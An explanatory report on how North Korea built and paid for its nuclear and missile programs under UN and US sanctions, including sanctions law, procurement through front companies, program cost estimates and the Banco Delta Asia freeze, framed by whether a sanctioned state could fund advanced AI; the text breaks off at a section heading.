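# How North Korea paid for nuclear weapons under sanctions, and whether a state could pay for AI the same way

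## The sanctions on North Korea and the question they raise about AI

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), has been under United Nations sanctions since October 2006, when it first tested a nuclear weapon. By the end of 2017 those sanctions covered most of the goods it had been selling abroad and nearly all of its dealings with foreign banks. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and several other governments have added sanctions of their own. Together, these sanctions leave the state with almost no lawful access to foreign banks and payment systems, and very little lawful income from trade.

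The economy under these sanctions is tiny. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimated the North's national income at about $33.8 billion in 2025, or 1.8% of the South's, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). That comes to roughly $1,300 per person. The figure is uncertain because Pyongyang publishes no official statistics, so the bank works from intelligence and trade data. *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*, from KEI, a Washington institute that studies the Korean economies, mentions that some specialists find the bank's estimates too optimistic. Even at twice the size, this would be by far the smallest economy of any nuclear-armed state.

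The arsenal has kept growing anyway. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute that counts the world's warheads each year, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea has around 60, plus enough fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb) for at least 30 more. It also thinks production of that material is speeding up. In August 2026 President Trump spoke of 57 weapons, and South Korea's defense minister answered with a range of 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). The minister later said his range came from a private research institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). The highest of these estimates is about twice the lowest, but all of them put the arsenal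 at dozens of warheads.

### The UN resolutions

The UN Security Council, whose sanctions decisions bind every member state, tightened the sanctions on North Korea after each nuclear test and after several missile and rocket launches. It publishes a list of the measures with the resolution and paragraph behind each, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022) matches the resolutions to the events that prompted them.

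| Resolution | Date | Prompted by | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Embargo on heavy weapons and on nuclear and missile goods; ban on luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans for people in the weapons programs |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Wider arms embargo; cargo inspections on reasonable suspicion; curbs on funding for the weapons programs; a panel of experts to monitor compliance |
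| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Blocks on money transfers and bulk cash linked to banned activity; some inspections compulsory |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch | Inspection of all cargo; first bans on mineral exports; closure of North Korean bank branches and correspondent accounts abroad |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports; closure of foreign banks' offices and accounts inside North Korea |
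| 2371 | August 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports and joint ventures; limits on oil imports; no new permits for North Korean workers abroad |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Test of the Hwasong-15 intercontinental missile | Tighter oil limits; ban on food and machinery exports and on imports of machinery, vehicles and metals; return of workers within 24 months |

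Two further resolutions, 2087 in January 2013 and 2356 in June 2017, mainly added names to the list of sanctioned people and organizations.

Until 2016 the Council targeted the weapons programs and the people who ran them. Even the financial rules of 2013 applied only where there was a link to illicit activity, according to the *FACT SHEET UN Security Council Resolution 2094 on North Korea*, so a bank that knew of no such link could continue doing business with the country. With Resolution 2270 in 2016, the Council began to target North Korea's ordinary export earnings as well, because money from coal can buy machine tools for a missile factory just as money from arms sales can. The US ambassador told the Council that the resolution went further than any other sanctions regime in two decades, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s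 Republic of Korea* (2016). It still allowed coal and iron exports if the sales served only people's livelihoods. The 2017 resolutions removed that exception and extended the bans to most remaining exports, though how much income North Korea lost is disputed.

### How US sanctions reach foreign banks

UN resolutions bind governments, which then have to police their own banks and traders. US financial sanctions act on foreign banks more directly because of how dollar payments work.

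Banks outside the United States generally make dollar payments through correspondent accounts, accounts that one bank holds at another. Suppose a trading company in China owes $1 million to a supplier in Malaysia. The company's bank tells the US bank where it keeps its dollars to take $1 million out of its account. The money moves to the account that the supplier's bank keeps in the United States, often at a second US bank, and the supplier's bank then credits the supplier. Neither company has dealt with an American, but the payment has gone through at least one US bank, which has to obey US law. If that bank learns that the goods are for North Korea, it must stop the payment.

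Primary sanctions are prohibitions on Americans. According to the law firm Willkie, they bar any US person from supplying goods, technology or services to North Korea, or from helping a foreigner do a deal that would be off limits to an American. A foreign bank can get around this by handling the payment in Chinese yuan, which need not pass through New York.

Secondary sanctions address that way out by penalizing third-country firms and banks that deal with a sanctioned party, even for conduct outside US jurisdiction, as K&L Gates' *Significant New Russia Iran and North Korea Sanctions Legislation Signed Into Law* (2017) explains. In September 2017, Executive Order 13810 gave the US Treasury the power to punish any foreign bank that knowingly handles significant trade with North Korea, in whatever currency. The Treasury can order US banks to close the offender's correspondent accounts, or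 it can freeze the offender's property in the United States. Losing dollar accounts could ruin a bank with international customers, while North Korean business is worth very little to it. Most banks therefore turn North Korean customers away without waiting for an order, and the Treasury seldom has to carry out the threat.

The threat is weaker against some banks than others. A small provincial bank with no dollar business has little to lose. A very large Chinese bank has much more to lose, but its managers may doubt that Washington would cut it off, because doing so would also hurt the American companies and investors who deal with it. The Treasury can't use the threat to stop payments that involve no bank, such as a suitcase of cash or a swap of artillery shells for oil.

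### Who monitors compliance

The Security Council oversees the sanctions through a committee of its fifteen members, known as the 1718 Committee after the resolution that created it. The committee decides by consensus, so a single member can keep a name off the sanctions list. In 2024 the list had 80 people and 75 organizations, and no names had been added since March 2018.

The Panel of Experts, which the Council set up in 2009, investigated breaches of the sanctions. It had seven members at first and eight from 2013, according to the UN Security Council (2018). The panel gathered evidence from governments and its own inquiries, and it named ships, companies and banks in its reports. It could recommend action but could not penalize anyone. Its mandate ended on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal.

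Eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to carry on the work outside the UN. They are the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, announced in a joint statement in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities (Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 2025).

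The change affects how far to trust the evidence. The Panel of Experts included Chinese and Russian members, so a finding that all its members signed had passed some hostile review. The MSMT has no Chinese or Russian members and relies on what its participating governments and private companies share. All eleven governments want the sanctions to continue. Its reports are often the most detailed public source available, but its totals are worth checking against other estimates where any exist.

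### What "maximal" means

People often call the sanctions on North Korea maximal. That is fair as a description of their legal scope, which is about the widest the Security Council has ever applied to a country. They cover arms, minerals, seafood, textiles, labor, shipping, banking, joint ventures and scientific cooperation. A "catch-all" clause also requires states to block any item that could contribute to the weapons programs, listed or not.

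North Korea's isolation is incomplete even in law. The country may still import up to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined fuel a year, and it may buy food and medicine. Each of its embassies may keep one bank account.

Enforcement is much further from maximal, because it is up to 193 governments, many of which have little capacity for it or little interest in it. According to SIPRI's *Is United Nations Security Council Resolution 2094 tougher than previous resolutions?*, the strength of the 2013 measures would depend on the willingness and resources of the states that had to apply them. In 2016 the Panel of Experts saw "serious questions about the efficacy" of the whole regime, as Arms Control Today's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions* reported. The Security Council asks every UN member state to report what it has done to carry out each resolution. By August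 2018, 110 had done so for resolution 2270 and only 60 for resolution 2397, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet*. These counts suggest that much of the world was paying little attention, though they are a crude measure, since a government can file a report and do nothing, or act and file no report.

The gap between the sanctions' scope and their enforcement affects what anyone can learn from the case. If North Korea obtained something despite the sanctions, it may have done so because no sanctions could have stopped it, or because a particular government chose not to apply them. These explanations have very different implications for a future attempt to isolate a state.

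### How exchanges hold cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Coins belong to an address on the ledger. Anyone who has the address's private key, a long secret number, can sign a transaction that sends the coins to another address. No bank has to approve the transfer, and normally nobody can reverse it.

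Many owners never handle a key because they leave their coins with an exchange, a company where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency. The exchange pools the coins at addresses it controls and records in its own database how much it owes each customer. It keeps some in "hot wallets", which are connected to the internet so that it can pay withdrawals quickly, and most of the rest in "cold wallets", whose keys stay offline and whose transactions often need several employees' signatures. At a large exchange, a few signatures may therefore be enough to move billions of dollars of customers' money. A thief who copies the keys, or tricks the employees into signing the wrong transaction, can empty a wallet in minutes.

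Cryptocurrency theft appeals to a state without bank access because the theft itself touches no correspondent account. The MSMT says that North Korea has stolen and fraudulently obtained billions of dollars for its weapons programs through cryptocurrency theft and other online schemes. Spending the proceeds is harder. The ledger is public, so investigators can follow stolen coins from address to address, and thieves respond by laundering the coins, moving them around until their origin is hard to trace. Most sellers of machinery or fuel want ordinary money, so the thieves also have to cash out, converting the coins into currency or goods. They may use an over-the-counter broker, a dealer who exchanges coins privately. They may also pass through a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins avoid the price swings of other coins, but the company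 that issues them can often freeze them.

### AI chips, training compute and open-weight models

A large AI model consists of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers find good values for them by training: the model predicts the next piece of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly, and this repeats trillions of times. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

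training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One AI chip, a processor built for this work and sold mainly for data centers, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It would need about 500 years. Two thousand such chips would need three months.

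Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take far more than this. Their developers have to assemble very large numbers of chips in one place, with the electricity to run them. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and most are made in Taiwan. Selling these chips to North Korea is already illegal because the machinery ban in resolution 2397 covers customs categories that include computers and integrated circuits.

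A state can also get a model without training one. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download is free, so there is no payment for a bank to refuse. Running the model still takes chips, and the supply of chips limits how many copies the state can run at once and how much further it can train the model.

### The question

The comparison with AI comes from proposals for a halt agreement, a treaty whose members would stop developing superintelligent AI (systems far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) and try to stop non-members from developing it. Cutting off non-members' money is an obvious thing to try before force, but North Korea is the usual example of a state that such pressure did not stop. In a note on the 2017 resolutions, the law firm Steptoe expected North Korea's case to shape opinion on whether sanctions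 can substitute for military force in the hardest situations.

North Korea got its weapons despite the sanctions, though the sanctions may still have limited what it could buy. A state in the same position might not be able to get advanced AI, because AI and nuclear weapons may differ in cost, in how much a country can make for itself, and in how many foreign sellers it needs. The question is whether a state cut off from world finance could pay for advanced AI development the way North Korea paid for its nuclear weapons and missiles. That depends on how much money North Korea obtained despite the sanctions, how it did so and who helped, and on whether anyone would sell such a state the chips once it had the money.

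## How the nuclear weapons and missiles were built, and what they cost

North Korea started work on the reactor that supplied its first bomb material around 1979, some 27 years before the first UN sanctions. More than half of the program's history falls in this period. North Korea's trade was already restricted. The United States had banned business with it since the Korean War, Western governments limited exports of nuclear technology, and few banks would lend to it after it defaulted on its foreign debts in the 1970s. But it could sell what it liked to anyone not bound by the American embargo, keep the proceeds in foreign banks and spend them on whatever a seller would ship.

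### Plutonium

North Korea's first bomb material was plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Chemists then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium from it, a process called reprocessing.

The Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear scientists from 1956, and in the 1960s it supplied a small research reactor at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometers north of Pyongyang. It did not supply the means to make plutonium in quantity, so North Korean engineers built a second reactor themselves, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and started it in 1986. They followed the general design of Britain's first power reactors, which the British had described in open publications. The design suited a country with few suppliers because it runs on natural uranium and needs no enrichment plant. The reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, resembles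 one that a group of European governments had built in Belgium and had also documented publicly.

North Korea mines and mills its own uranium at Pyongsan. The EU (2026), citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, described an expansion of that work in September 2026.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and IAEA inspectors who arrived in 1992 concluded that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium-producing reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and reprocessed about 8,000 fuel rods stored since 1994. By the time the Security Council first imposed sanctions, North Korea had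 enough plutonium for several bombs and had bought very little abroad to get it.

But the reactor produces too little plutonium for an arsenal of dozens of warheads, so North Korea needed a second source of material. It reportedly declared a plutonium stock of 37 kilograms in 2008. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), the nuclear chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, puts the stock at about 40 kilograms at the start of 2025, after subtracting what the tests used. The latest round of reprocessing probably added four to six kilograms, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025).

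### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers usually want more than 90%. A centrifuge plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in long chains of machines called cascades. Centrifuges are much harder to build than a 1950s reactor, and North Korea did need foreign help with them.

North Korea's centrifuge technology came from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who had copied European centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges and coached its engineers. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles at about the same time, and its Ghauri missile, tested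 in 1998, is a version of North Korea's Nodong. Many Western analysts suspect that the two countries swapped missiles for centrifuges, but Pakistani officials have maintained that they paid for the missiles in cash. A swap would not have involved a bank, so financial sanctions could not have stopped it even if there had been any.

A working enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, so two dozen could serve only as samples to copy. In November 2010 North Korea showed such a plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His trip report, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), describes a hall of centrifuges with a control room that would have fitted into a modern American plant. His hosts said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges, that it had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment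 effort) a year, and that construction had begun in April 2009. Hecker doubted that anyone could build such a plant so fast without practice, and he concluded that another one probably existed elsewhere. The IAEA now identifies an enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

By 2010, two UN resolutions prohibited sales of nuclear equipment to North Korea. The country responded in part by ending its reliance on these imports. In 2013, Joshua Pollack and R. Scott Kemp used North Korean technical journals and state media to argue that it had learned to make the most important centrifuge parts at home, possibly as early as 2009. Their evidence was indirect, but later events fit their conclusion well.

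North Korea has expanded uranium enrichment fastest under the strictest sanctions. It began building another plant at Yongbyon in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, and Kim Jong Un toured it on 3 June 2026. The IAEA thinks the new plant could hold up to 28 cascades and that an annex at Kangson began operating in January, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). North Korea then extended the original Yongbyon plant in about six weeks in the autumn, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

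VERTIC, a London group that studies how to verify treaties, estimates the combined capacity at 90,900 SWU a year, more than eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. That could yield about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one weapon, so that would be enough for about 13 weapons a year if the plants ran at full capacity. No inspector has been inside since 2009, and outsiders rely on satellite images and on photographs that North Korea chose to publish.

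### The six nuclear tests

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, all underground at Punggye-ri in the northeast. The table gives yields as ranges of published estimates, in kilotons of TNT, and magnitudes from the US Geological Survey.

| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield | UN sanctions before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | Under 1 | None |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2–5 | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxuries |
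| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 6–16 | The same, with a wider arms embargo and cargo inspections |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 7–16 | Further controls on finance and cargo |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 10–25 | First limits on mineral exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 100–300 | Full bans on coal, iron and seafood exports |

Seismologists work out the yield from the strength of the shock. One widely used formula for explosions in hard rock is

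magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A tenfold increase in yield therefore adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, so a small error in the magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield. For the 2017 test, the international network that monitors nuclear explosions measured a magnitude of 6.1, which corresponds to about 160 kilotons. The US figure of 6.3 corresponds to about 290 kilotons. The depth of the device and the type of rock add more uncertainty. Even so, this last test was several times larger than any before it, which is consistent with North Korea's statement that it had exploded a hydrogen bomb.

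Very little is publicly known about foreign help with the warheads. Investigators found a Chinese bomb design among the papers Khan's network had sold to Libya, but nobody has shown whether North Korea also received it. North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017. It dynamited two tunnel entrances in 2018 but began restoring tunnels in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), and US military intelligence thinks the country could test again whenever it chose.

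### Missiles from Soviet designs

North Korea built its first ballistic missiles by copying Soviet Scuds. It obtained a few from Egypt around 1980, took them apart, and flew its own version in 1984. By 1993 it had the Nodong, a larger missile built on the same principles, which can reach most of Japan.

These missiles also earned money. Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Pakistan bought North Korean missiles or the technology to make them, and no UN rule prohibited the sales until 2006. US military officials in Seoul said in 2003 that missile exports had brought in more than $500 million in 2001. If that is roughly right, the missile program at times paid for itself, perhaps with money left over for nuclear weapons.

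The collapse of the Soviet Union gave North Korea another source of technology. In late 1992, Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped dozens of specialists from a missile design bureau who were leaving for Pyongyang. Others probably got through. North Korea's later Musudan missile closely resembled the R-27, a Soviet submarine-launched missile whose engine was much more efficient than the Scud's.

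North Korea struggled to master that engine. It launched the Musudan about eight times in 2016, and only one flight clearly succeeded. In March 2017 it ground-tested a different, more powerful engine, and in May it flew a missile that used it. In July it tested its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, twice, and in November it tested the Hwasong-15, which can probably reach the whole continental United States. All three intercontinental tests succeeded, about a year after the repeated failures of the shorter-range Musudan.

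### The dispute over the 2017 engines

The speed of that change made some analysts doubt that the engine was North Korea's own. Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies argued in *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success* (2017) that it was a modified RD-250, a Soviet engine once built at the Yuzhmash factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. In photographs, the two engines matched in size and several visible features. Elleman thought criminal networks had probably smuggled engines out of Ukraine or Russia, where poorly paid workers had access to old stock. He did not accuse either government of taking part.

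Ukraine denied it, and the head of its space agency said the factory had made such engines only for Russia and had stopped in 2001. Within days, US intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea could probably make the engines itself. Another objection was that the original RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the engine tested in March 2017 had one, so somebody must have redesigned it.

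Elleman makes a strong case that the design is Soviet, which few specialists dispute, but his case that the engines were smuggled is weaker. North Korea was certainly seeking missile technology in Ukraine, where a court in 2012 imprisoned two North Koreans who had tried to obtain secret missile documents in Dnipro. But documents or a few sample engines may have been enough for it to make its own. It has since built the much larger Hwasong-17, which appears to use four chambers of the same type, and flown it several times. A small smuggled batch would not have lasted that long. Whatever crossed the border was probably compact and cheap compared with North Korea's existing factories, and there is no public evidence of what it paid.

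### Solid fuel

Crews usually have to fuel a liquid-fueled missile shortly before launch, and the tanker trucks around it are visible from above. A solid-fueled missile leaves the factory with its propellant already inside, so it is easier to move, hide and fire at short notice. Large solid motors are hard to make because a crack in the propellant can destroy the missile.

North Korea learned to build solid-fueled missiles by starting with smaller ones. In the 1990s it obtained the Tochka, a short-range Soviet missile, probably from Syria, and copied it. It flew a solid-fueled missile from a submarine in 2016 and a land version in 2017. It introduced a family of short-range missiles starting in 2019, then two solid-fueled intercontinental missiles, the Hwasong-18 in 2023 and the Hwasong-19 in 2024. A third, the Hwasong-20, appeared in October 2025, but the Congressional Research Service had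 seen no sign of a flight test by October 2026.

The Hwasong-18 is the best evidence of what North Korea could develop after 2017, when it had lost nearly all its legal trade. The physicist Theodore Postol argued in 2023 that Russia must have supplied the missile because it was so similar to Russia's Topol-M. Other missile specialists disagreed, pointing out that North Korea had first spent years building smaller motors and running ground tests. It seems more likely that North Korea developed the missile itself, though it may have had some outside advice.

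### Buying parts through front companies

North Korea kept needing foreign materials, machine tools and electronics, no matter how much it made at home. It usually had a trading company with an innocent name place the order, often from China, and lie to the seller about who would use the goods. To the seller, the company looked like an ordinary customer, and it paid by ordinary bank transfer.

A German criminal case shows the method in detail. In 2002 Yun Ho Jin, a former North Korean diplomat at the IAEA in Vienna, was buying for a company called Namchongang Trading. He ordered high-strength aluminum tubes from Optronic, a small firm in southern Germany. German officials warned Optronic's owner that he would need an export license, but he went ahead without one. In April 2003 a French container ship, the *Ville de Virgo*, left Hamburg carrying 22 tons of the tubes. The papers named a Chinese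 aircraft manufacturer as the customer. German intelligence had worked out where the tubes were really going, and the ship's owners had them unloaded in Egypt. Specialists later matched the tubes to the outer casings of a European centrifuge design. A German court sentenced Optronic's owner to four years in prison.

Customs officers and intelligence stopped this shipment, but nobody had blocked the payments, and no UN sanctions were yet in force that would have required it. The Security Council did not sanction Yun and Namchongang until July 2009. Sixteen months later Hecker saw the centrifuge hall, so North Korea must have found other suppliers or learned to do without them.

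False descriptions still worked after sanctions began. In 2011 a Chinese company delivered six very large off-road trucks to a buyer who had certified that they would carry timber. In April 2012 the trucks carried missiles in a parade in Pyongyang. The Panel of Experts traced them and published China's explanation in 2013. South Korea's navy also recovered wreckage from the sea of the rocket that put a North Korean satellite into orbit in December 2012. The panel studied the wreckage and found parts from China, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and the former Soviet Union. Many were ordinary commercial goods that no export-control list covered.

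Much newer evidence comes from a North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, on 2 January 2024 and was examined by Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons. *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports more than 290 foreign electronic parts, most of them from companies based in the United States. Most of the date marks were from 2021 to 2023, and the organization concluded that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. Six years into the strictest sanctions, North Korea thus still depended on foreign electronics and was still getting them within months of manufacture. These parts are among the hardest goods to control because they are small and cheap, and distributors sell them by the million.

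### The arsenal in late 2026

SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads, 10 more than it estimated a year earlier and 30 more than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Kristensen and Korda think nearly all are simple fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear. They know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile, although it has flown such missiles many times. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that it had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles.

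The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 90. Kristensen and Korda led the writing of both this estimate and SIPRI's, so the two aren't independent. Euronews (2026) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke only of "a few dozen warheads" when he visited Seoul in April 2026.

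All these counts depend on how much uranium North Korea has enriched, which nobody outside the country knows well. The yearbook's appendix on fissile material gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kilograms for the start of 2025. That is enough for 12 to 67 weapons by the IAEA's benchmark. SIPRI's figure for a year later, at least 90 possible warheads, implies either a stock near or above the top of that range or weapons that need less material than the benchmark.

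On 25 November 2026 Kim Jong Un inspected a nuclear materials plant, a plant for nuclear-powered equipment and the country's nuclear weapons institute to review the year's production, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026), which relied on North Korean state media. He also viewed warhead designs and rejected the idea of seeking "recognition" from other countries (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*). The analyst Ankit Panda considers it Kim's most significant inspection of warheads since 2023 and suggests it may also have been a message to Washington about arms control (Panda, 2026, *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*). A week later, satellite images showed the start of a large new building beside the main Yongbyon reactor (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea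 starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*).

### What the program cost

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean state research institute, produced two estimates in 2022, which the lawmaker Shin Won-sik released. One covers the 33 missiles that North Korea had launched that year by early June. KIDA assumed that materials cost $20–30 million for each of the six intercontinental missiles, $10–15 million for the one intermediate-range missile and $3–5 million for each of the 26 short-range missiles, a total of $208–325 million. It then roughly doubled this total to cover labor and other costs, which gave $400–650 million.

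KIDA also estimated that North Korea had spent $1.1–1.6 billion on nuclear weapons since the 1970s, excluding missiles. A 2012 South Korean government estimate was very close, at $1.1–1.5 billion, about half of it for building the facilities. North Korea carried out four more tests and expanded enrichment in the ten years between the two estimates, so the newer figure is probably too low if the older one was right. The 2012 estimate added about $1.7 billion for missiles, for a total of around $3 billion.

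The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) publishes yearly figures for all nuclear-armed states. For North Korea they range from $589 million to $856 million for the years 2019 to 2024. ICAN had no budget to work from, so in its early editions it started with South Korean estimates of national income, assumed that about a third went to the military, and assumed that nuclear weapons took 6% of that. With the Bank of Korea's figure for 2025, the calculation is

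$33.8 billion × 1/3 × 0.06 ≈ $680 million.

If the military's share were a quarter, the result would be about $510 million. A change in the program itself, such as a doubling of warhead production, would not change this kind of estimate until somebody revised the assumptions.

ICAN's figures for those six years add up to about $4 billion, two and a half times KIDA's highest figure for five decades of nuclear work. Part of the gap arises because ICAN also tries to include the missiles that carry the warheads. Most of the rest comes from their different methods. KIDA estimated the cost of particular items and could miss any it didn't know about, while ICAN took a fixed percentage of an uncertain total.

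Adding $600 million a year for 2013 to 2026 to the $3 billion estimated in 2012 puts the program's total cost at roughly $11 billion, or about a third of one year's national income. This estimate mixes two methods and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even twice that amount would be far from expensive by the standards of other nuclear-armed states.

Nobody can estimate the cost much better, for several reasons. North Korea announces the percentage of its state budget that goes to defense, usually about 16%, but not the amount, and much military spending probably sits outside that budget. The arms factories belong to a separate organization, the Second Economic Commission, whose plants Kim toured in September 2026 (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). The factories use domestic steel, coal and uranium at prices the state sets.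 Soldiers do much of the construction during years of compulsory service. For a long time an official monthly wage was worth less than a dollar at market exchange rates, so an engineer's pay could be almost nothing in dollars, while the same work would cost thousands in South Korea.

Daniel Pinkston, a specialist in Seoul, told The Washington Times (2026) that the real cost of those engineers is the other work they would have done, though he added that their skills would not transfer easily to farming. For a financially isolated country, the more useful number would be how much foreign currency the program needs, since sanctions cannot reach ore, conscripts or local steel. Neither KIDA nor ICAN reports that amount separately. It must be smaller than the total, and perhaps much smaller.

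### What North Korea already had by 2016

By March 2016, when the Security Council began to target ordinary export income, North Korea had carried out four nuclear tests. It had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant and at least one enrichment plant, and could probably make most centrifuge parts itself. It had missiles that could reach South Korea and Japan, and it had put two satellites into orbit. It also made computer-controlled machine tools, which are needed to make precise parts, and had developed them partly from imported models. The most important foreign transfers, Khan's centrifuges and the Soviet missile designs, were all at least a decade old, except possibly the 2017 engine.

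Most of the arsenal is newer than that. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 10 warheads in January 2016, so it has probably assembled around five-sixths of today's total since then. The largest nuclear test, every intercontinental missile flight and most of the present enrichment capacity also came later. Purchases made before the sanctions became strict therefore don't explain the whole program. North Korea had already obtained the knowledge and the basic industry, which let it expand with comparatively small purchases from abroad. Sanctions may have made those purchases slower and more expensive, but there is no good public estimate of the effect.

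## The Banco Delta Asia freeze, 2005 to 2007

Financial pressure clearly hurt North Korea at least once, a year before the first UN sanctions. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small family-controlled bank in Macau, of helping North Korea launder money. Macau is a Chinese territory with its own laws and bank regulator, and North Korean companies had banked there for decades. The Macau authorities soon froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks in other countries began turning North Koreans away.

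### What section 311 allows

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank, a country or a type of account a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury needs "reasonable grounds" but doesn't have to win a trial. If the bank sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence that the bank never sees. The Treasury can then order US banks to take any of five special measures. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, lists them in *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005). Four make US banks keep records or collect information. The fifth bans or restricts correspondent accounts, which a foreign bank needs for dollar payments.

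The finding does not close any accounts. Closing them requires a separate rule, which the Treasury proposed the same day, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Banco Delta Asia as Primary Money Laundering Concern*. The Treasury did not make the rule final until March 2007. US banks could still legally deal with Banco Delta Asia during those eighteen months, when most of the damage happened.

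### The run on the bank

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth-smallest commercial bank in Macau, with about 340 employees, about $35 million in equity and about $318 million in deposits. If American banks closed its accounts, it could no longer make dollar payments, and other banks would hesitate to deal with it. Depositors could see that the bank might fail, and those who withdrew first were the most likely to be paid in full.

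The Hong Kong Monetary Authority alerted every bank in the city the next day in *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005). Banco Delta Asia's chairman, Stanley Au, called the charges "a big joke" and said his group had moved enough money to Macau to meet withdrawals, according to Radio Free Asia's *Macau Calls For Calm in Wake of U.S. Money-Laundering Charge* (2005). Depositors withdrew more than $130 million, about 40% of all deposits, in a single trading day, according to the South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table*.

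The bank stopped all transactions for its North Korean customers, and Macau's monetary authority took over its management. The authority then froze 52 accounts linked to North Korea, according to NCNK's *In the News*, a chronology by an American group that favors engagement with the country. US officials later stressed that the freeze was Macau's decision. Legally it was, but Macau would hardly have acted without the American finding.

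The $25 million frozen was a small sum even for North Korea. FinCEN cited an estimate that the country earned about $500 million a year from crime, so the frozen money was less than three weeks of that income.

### How other banks reacted

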